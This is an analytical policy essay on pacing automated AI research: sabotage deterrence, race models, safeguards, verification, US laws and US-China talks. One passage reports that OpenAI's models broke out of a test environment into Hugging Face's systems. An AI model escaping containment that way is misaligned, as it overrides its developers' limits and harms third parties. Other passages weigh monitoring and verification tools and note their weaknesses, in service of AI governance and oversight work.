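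Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend deterrence by sabotage partly by arguing that capable states would probably threaten it whether or not anyone recommended it, so it is better to make the threats stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats such threats as a possible default and lists precedents for sabotage, including American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, Allied sabotage of Germany's in the Second World War, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These precedents are not very reassuring, because the Allies were already at war with Germany, neither Iran nor North Korea could retaliate as China could, and North Korea got the bomb anyway.

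In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr of RAND argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Neither would know when to strike, because progress comes in many small steps and intelligence about it is poor. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack could also block it. Meanwhile, each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

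*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence has some promise because it would slow both sides down. But if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only missile threats would remain as a deterrent, which would be dangerously unstable.

Automated AI research makes the timing problem worse. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines what such a regime would need in order to deter, including a level of progress that outsiders can detect in time to stop it. Even METR, with inside access to Anthropic, could only place the company's speedup within a wide range, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know much less. Once the methods have spread, destroying one data center would also do less to stop them.

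### Riding it out

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to survive the arrival of AGI however it happens, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient, so that attacking it would achieve little, and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as they appear.

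Mazarr's alternative to MAIM has much in common with this. It combines a public commitment not to attack the other side's AI projects with better intelligence, continued investment in AI and resilience throughout society. Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the Cold War backwards, because peace in that period depended on each side being able to survive a first strike and retaliate, which made striking first pointless.

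Rideout therefore conflicts with MAIM, which works only if AI projects stay vulnerable to sabotage. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly limited defenses that could have undermined nuclear deterrence. Rideout protects AI projects with dispersed data centers, spare capacity and stronger security. Mueller points out that most of these measures add little offensive power, so they should not alarm rivals much. But a rival that relied on sabotage for its own safety might well feel less secure.

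Rideout looks like the better option because it is useful whether progress is gradual or abrupt and does not require perfect intelligence. Its main weakness is that companies would have to pay for protection in advance and accept some inefficiency, which they may resist if they don't see the need. It could also fail if a rival's abilities improved faster than anyone could build defences. It mainly addresses conflict between states, so it does little about a company that keeps its best models to itself.

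### When dangerous abilities spread widely

Fast spread reduces the leaders' power but gives more people the means to cause harm. Fearon considers this wider access a greater threat than a rival's wonder weapon. He argues that if AI let anyone design and release a deadly, infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. He also expects small groups to run better propaganda campaigns, which would make people less willing to trust anyone.

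Fist and colleagues cite research in which AI models designed working viral genomes and outperformed human virologists at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. Designing an agent is only part of making a weapon. Producing and delivering it on a large scale has been a major obstacle for terrorists, and authorities are more likely to notice those steps than the design work. An infectious pathogen would remove much of that obstacle because it spreads on its own.

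Most people who want to misuse AI need only a capable model. Automated research makes such models arrive sooner and gives defenders less time to prepare for each new ability. Defenders have until an open-weight model matches the frontier, which has recently taken about four to seven months for hacking ability. In that time, software companies can use the leading labs' models to find and fix flaws in their software. Fist and colleagues point to two programs that already allow this, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and the US government's 30-day early access.

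Biological threats are much harder to defend against in so little time. Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine was first authorised about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, and vaccinating people took much longer. A six-month lag may therefore be enough to patch important software but not to protect a population from a new disease. Slowing the spread of all AI would give biologists more time, but it would also leave the leaders with more power. Restricting only the most dangerous biological abilities would add less to the leaders' power, but every developer near the frontier would have to do it, including those that publish their weights.

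## What the pattern of spread means for agreement on safeguards

A safeguard against uses such as designing pathogens fails if one capable developer leaves it out, so each new developer near the frontier makes it less reliable. If each developer independently keeps the safeguard with probability 0.9, the chance that all of them keep it is 73 percent with three developers (0.9³) and 35 percent with ten (0.9¹⁰).

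Real developers influence one another. A company that sees a rival skip a slow safety test has a reason to skip its own, while a common law or auditor can hold every company to the test. In the extreme case, they all keep the safeguard or all drop it, so if each keeps it 90 percent of the time, all ten do so 90 percent of the time. Developers also differ in how careful they are. If three leaders each keep the safeguard with probability 0.99 and seven later adopters with probability 0.7, and they choose independently, the chance that all ten keep it is about 8 percent, and it would barely rise if the leaders always kept it.

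### Why a close race discourages caution

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which n teams try to build the first powerful AI. The model works like this:

- Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and μ. A large μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions).
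- The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e is enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, so each wins 1/n of the time. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

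s × e ÷ μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

More teams and more enmity both lower safety. When every team knows every other team's ability, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. At that level, the runner-up has nothing to gain by taking fewer precautions to overtake. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety of 0.3, and a leader with no lead takes no precautions.

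These are the model's chances of disaster when μ is 1, so that dropping every precaution makes up for the largest possible difference in ability:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's ability known | Own ability known | Everyone's ability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 10 | 1 | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
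| 10 | 0.5 | 80% | 83% | 82% |

The percentages mean little, because the model assumes that one team wins outright, that precautions always slow a team down and that only the winner's precautions matter. The last assumption fits a race to build a system that might escape control, but not the development of pathogens, where a careless tenth developer matters as much as a careless first one. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they make it safer when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own ability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins a large race.

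The finding about information weakens the case for having labs report how automated their research is, since a lab that learns its rival is close has more reason to hurry. But the teams in this model learn only about ability, and an agreement on safeguards needs information about whether rivals are being careful.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, study two countries, such as the United States and China. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that neglects risk. The first to build AGI gets A, and the other gets a smaller benefit, B. If only one accelerates, the careful country still has a chance x of being first, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost, c, for the added risk of catastrophe. Accelerating alone therefore pays when

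(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0.3, the left side is 16. The table gives each country's expected payoff for one shared cost below 16 and one above.

| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 60 each | 60 each |
| One races | 66 for the racer, 34 for the other | 46 for the racer, 14 for the other |
| Both race | 50 each | 30 each |

The first column is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so they end up with 50 each when they could have had 60. In the second, neither wants to race if the other is careful, but each still races if it expects the other to. The main obstacle is then a lack of trust, which a reliable way for each to check on the other could remove.

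Racing remains the outcome even when the shared cost is high because of the assumption that a single racer causes all of the risk, so a country whose rival is already racing adds no danger by joining in. If a second racer added more than 16 to the cost in this example, staying careful would be the better reply. Abraham and colleagues list the single-racer assumption among those they would like to relax, along with equal payoffs for both countries and a shared view of the risks.

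The game can also run over many rounds, with a fixed probability that AGI arrives in each one. Careful development then has to earn more than racing does before AGI arrives. In the example with a shared cost of 10, it has to earn 0.67 more per round if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, and 6 more if the chance is 50 percent. Agreements should therefore be easier to reach before automated research makes AGI likely to arrive soon. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a second RAND model. It starts from a more pessimistic game in which both countries sabotage each other, but it also finds that shared existential risk could make cooperation possible.

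Fast spread encourages caution in RAND's model because it raises B, since the loser soon gets most of the benefits. If B were 70, accelerating alone would gain only 6, and even a shared loss of 10 would deter it. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, fast spread adds teams and shrinks the lead, so everyone takes more risk. This second effect seems stronger among American labs so far. They are at most a few months apart, yet staff who signed a July letter about pacing said "intense competitive pressure" keeps any lab from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

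### Spending a lead on safety

Anthropic is now testing how much of a lead a company will give up. In late November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. That wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic also put off its next model by six weeks and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work.

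Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). The difference between 14 days and 90 makes sense for a company with close rivals. If OpenAI and Google are up to three months behind Anthropic, six weeks is about half of the largest lead Anthropic could have, and a 90-day wait could use up all of it. A wait reduces a company's lead by somewhat less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model, but a company that waited 90 days alone would still run a real risk of losing its lead.

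Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from its most dangerous stage, so the waits would total 84 days. His criticism of the number is fair, but a fixed wait has the advantage of slowing progress most when progress is fastest, since 14 days adds about 8 percent to a six-month research loop and nearly 50 percent to a one-month loop.

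A leader loses this option when a rival is close behind. The United States leads China by six to eight months, but no American company can use that lead to slow down alone, because each has American rivals much closer than that. A domestic law could let them slow down together. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that such a law would also slow China down, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and less to steal. Z.ai's trouble with its delayed flagship model suggests that this is partly true. But Chinese developers also do their own research, so a long American slowdown would still reduce the US lead.

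Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, propose lengthening the lead first. They estimate that tighter chip controls would add several months to it, and they cite an industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven more. They think the lead could exceed two years in the best case. American companies could then move compute from automated research to safety work without falling behind.

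The plan has two weak points. Nothing obliges the companies to spend the extra time on safety. And in Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the leader's caution depends on its lead divided by enmity, so if chip controls doubled the lead but also made each side twice as afraid of the other's success, the leader would be no more careful than before.

### Safeguards have to spread too

Horowitz's two requirements, money and organization, apply to safeguards as well as to weapons. Companies adopt better research methods because they gain from them, but most of the benefit of a safeguard goes to other people. A safeguard that works also has no demonstration point, since nobody sees the attacks it prevents. Failures are much easier to see. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. That incident did more to spread concern among AI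 staff than years of careful testing had.

Safeguards also differ in what they require and in whether they still work after a developer publishes a model's weights. These ratings are rough judgements.

| Safeguard | Money | Organization | Effect after publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from training data | Low | Some expertise in the dangerous subject | Lasts until someone retrains the model |
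| Watching for misuse and blocking accounts | Medium, and continuous | A permanent team | None |
| Fixing weaknesses after release | Low | Quick updates | Very little, since old copies remain |
| A waiting period before a model helps with research | Lost time | A rule that staff obey | None on other people's copies |
| A data center secure against foreign spies | Very high | Strict access rules | None, since anyone can copy the weights |

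Data filtering is the safeguard that spreads most easily. Fist and colleagues cite research in which developers removed a tiny fraction of the training data. The resulting model was weak in a dangerous field, such as making viruses more harmful, but just as good at everything else. A small developer could do this, and any copy of the weights keeps the protection. But there is not yet a robust way to stop someone training the dangerous knowledge back in.

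Open-weight developers can provide very few of the other safeguards. As AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* explains, the developer of an open model has little control over its use, whereas the developer of a closed one can fix weaknesses as people discover them. Late adopters also lack money for safeguards. Fist and colleagues quote a RAND estimate of $277–345 million for a highly secure data center large enough for a business, while MiniMax spent only about $190 million on research compute in 2025. A start-up with ten staff cannot afford such a data center or spare anyone to watch for misuse.

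Whether safeguards spread along with the capability depends largely on how followers get it. A laboratory that rents Claude also gets Anthropic's monitoring and fixes, whether it wants them or not, while one that downloads or steals a model's weights can remove most of the safeguards. When a government stops American companies from selling their models abroad, some customers will switch to open-weight models, so a ban meant to improve safety can slow the spread of safeguards more than the spread of capability.

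Developers that want to be careful also lack an agreed standard to follow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* finds no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, joint action or a pause.

### The instruments and the time they have

Chinese developers could have agents leading a quarter of their AI research between January and October 2027, if the estimates of who can adopt the method are roughly right. An agreement that covers only American companies may therefore miss several important adopters within a year.

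| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Who it covers | Would it survive wider spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July staff letter | A request to the US government | Nobody | It could build support for other measures |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with deadlines from December 31 | Six companies | Not without more members |
| Evaluators inside labs | Running | Anthropic and OpenAI | Only with many more evaluators |
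| California and New York laws | Passed | Frontier developers | Partly, but they require plans and not limits |
| Federal bans | Bills | Anyone under US law | Only with similar rules abroad |
| Compute limits with verification | Proposals | Developers with large data centers | While frontier research needs many chips |
| US–China dialogue | Begun | Two governments | Yes, if it produces rules that both enforce |
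| Paris Call | Signed | Six countries and ten companies | It can add members but sets no limits |

#### The July letter

Staff at frontier developers published the letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on July 28. It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison later gave the total as 1,324. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and staff at start-ups such as Thinking Machines. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, but it does not ask any company to slow down now.

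In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford says that many signatories don't want a pause but want the option of one. That probably explains how rivals could agree on the letter, and why it is so vague. Fist and colleagues point out that the letter doesn't specifically justify its claims that full automation is near, that automation would be dangerous, and that pacing is a good response. They find some empirical support for the first claim and think the other two rest more on qualitative arguments.

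#### Pacing and how to check it

Fist and colleagues define pacing more precisely. Governments and companies would first decide which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A developer that crossed a threshold would have incentives to shift staff and compute to safety research, to making society more resilient, or to putting existing AI to wider use. Lifland and colleagues instead define pacing as controlling when AI systems above a given capability level appear in a country.

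Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a third version, in which each company logs every job its chips run, publishes the totals by type of work and lets an independent auditor check them. A cap would then limit the share of computing used to make models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 64 to 19 percent and the share for serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay very rapid self-improvement by a year, which they say is probably not enough. Their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown if companies try to cheat, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means six percentage points, a company with a 15 percent cap could secretly use about 21 percent, or about 40 percent more than its limit.

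Between countries, verification is harder because neither side will show the other its work. Fist and colleagues describe four techniques:

- Meters on a data center record things like power use, which differs between training a model and running one.
- Secure features inside the chips report what code they are running.
- Spot checks rerun a small sample of jobs to confirm that the results match, much as a tax office audits only some returns.
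- A trusted AI inspector looks at secret records, reports only whether the other side has kept the agreement, and then has its memory wiped.

None of these tools is ready, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on the problem. Fist and colleagues want the US government and industry to set up a consortium that would pay for test hardware, run competitions in which teams try to cheat without getting caught, and build one fully verifiable data center. They warn that without such tools, pacing could amount to a pause.

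Automated research agents that write code and plan experiments run a model rather than train one, so on a power meter they may look much like a service for customers. A meter would have a better chance of spotting the experiments, which involve training. Logs of the kind Dean and Larsen propose could distinguish the agents from a service for customers, but only if the auditor can trust the logs.

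Wider spread weakens every method that relies on counting chips. Fist and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability may be falling at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a job that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in a year and 1,000 in two. Inspectors can find 100,000 chips by their power lines and cooling, but 1,000 would fit in an ordinary building. Compute limits can therefore cover frontier capabilities for some years, but not older ones. Intelligence agencies would also have to look for unreported data centers.

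#### Laws and proposed bans

California and New York already require frontier developers to publish safety plans that cover models they use only internally. According to Fist and colleagues, neither law would have made OpenAI disclose its July break-in. The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours and send the Commerce Department regular summaries of the risks from internal use. These rules would give the government more information about automated research without slowing it.

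Some members of Congress want to go further. According to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026), Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reported a broader bill in September. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Violators could get up to 20 years in prison.

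The bill covers any system that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Reason magazine argued in November that this would criminalise existing AI, and the wording does look broad enough. A ban would reach every developer in the United States, including start-ups that no voluntary agreement covers. But setting up a cabinet department would probably take more time than the country's lead over China amounts to, so Chinese developers could be level or ahead by the end of the pause unless they also stopped. The bill makes an international ban a goal of US policy, and that ban would have to be in place first.

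#### Auditors and evaluators

Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have signed an accord with the White House, promising to hire outside auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by January 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The promises are voluntary, and the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Amazon, which developed the open-weight Ergo, is not among the six.

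Evaluators already working inside labs see more. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that Anthropic had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR and three other organizations. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

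This is currently the best check on what companies say about their own research, and METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup came from similar access. It doesn't scale easily. Placing six evaluators at each of ten developers would take 60 people who can judge frontier research and who could earn far more by joining the labs. Chinese companies are also unlikely to admit American evaluators, so they would need Chinese ones whose findings Washington could trust.

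#### Talks and declarations

The talks between the United States and China are the only instrument that includes the governments of both leading groups of developers. Fist and colleagues recommend using the dialogue that began in September to write joint guidelines on automated research and to discuss which verification tools each side would accept. They note that companies from both countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024.

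The public results are thin so far. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, President Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). In a more technical effort alongside the official one, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation to explore what the two countries could verify and where the limits lie.

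An agreement between the two governments could still work after a good deal of spread, because each government could enforce it on dozens of domestic companies. It would not cover developers elsewhere, and both countries' companies use data centers abroad. Fist and colleagues therefore also want the ten members of an international network of AI institutes, including Britain, Japan and Kenya, to develop common guidelines with China.

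The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, is easier to join and demands much less. Signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared warnings could still help late adopters, who have the least experience with what can go wrong.

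### Objections to slowing down

Slowing AI research could delay new medicines and economic growth. Fist and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that pacing need not slow innovation overall, since compute taken from research could run existing models for more people. That works best for applications that today's models can already handle, and it would not help a patient who needs a drug that only a later model could design. Axios also reports that about 40 percent of the stock market depends on the AI boom, so politicians will be reluctant to approve anything that might end it. Investors do not object to every delay, though. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after it announced its waiting period, although they had fallen the week before.

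A more serious objection is that voluntary safeguards put whoever adopts them at a disadvantage. A company that waits 14 days loses a little ground to one that doesn't, and if that loss grew, careful companies would fall behind and have less influence on how the industry behaves. Fist and colleagues say good policy should not systematically disadvantage careful companies and countries. Domestic rules meet that standard between American companies but not between the United States and China. Anthropic's proposal in June, as Scientific American described it, depended on the leading labs taking part and on a credible way to show that they had slowed.

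Rules can also entrench the companies that are already ahead. Large firms can afford secure data centers, auditors and legal teams, and small ones often cannot. Even a cap on research compute could help a leader. In Dean and Larsen's example, the company ends up with more than twice as much compute for serving customers, so a leader could earn more while it slows down and use the money to buy more chips for when the cap ends. A threshold that exempts small developers would protect start-ups, but it would also exempt some of the open-weight developers whose models spread most widely. No threshold avoids both problems, but setting a high one for research limits and a low one for basic steps such as data filtering would reduce them.

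Sceptics doubt that the companies mean what they promise. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that Anthropic's June proposal was not "a genuine call to slow down" and that Amodei wants to keep going at full speed. The six-week delay and the staff moves are some evidence against that, since the company gave something up in both cases. But outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic keeps a new model out of its research for 14 days. An embedded evaluator could check by looking at which model each research job called, which is much simpler than measuring how fast the company's research is going.
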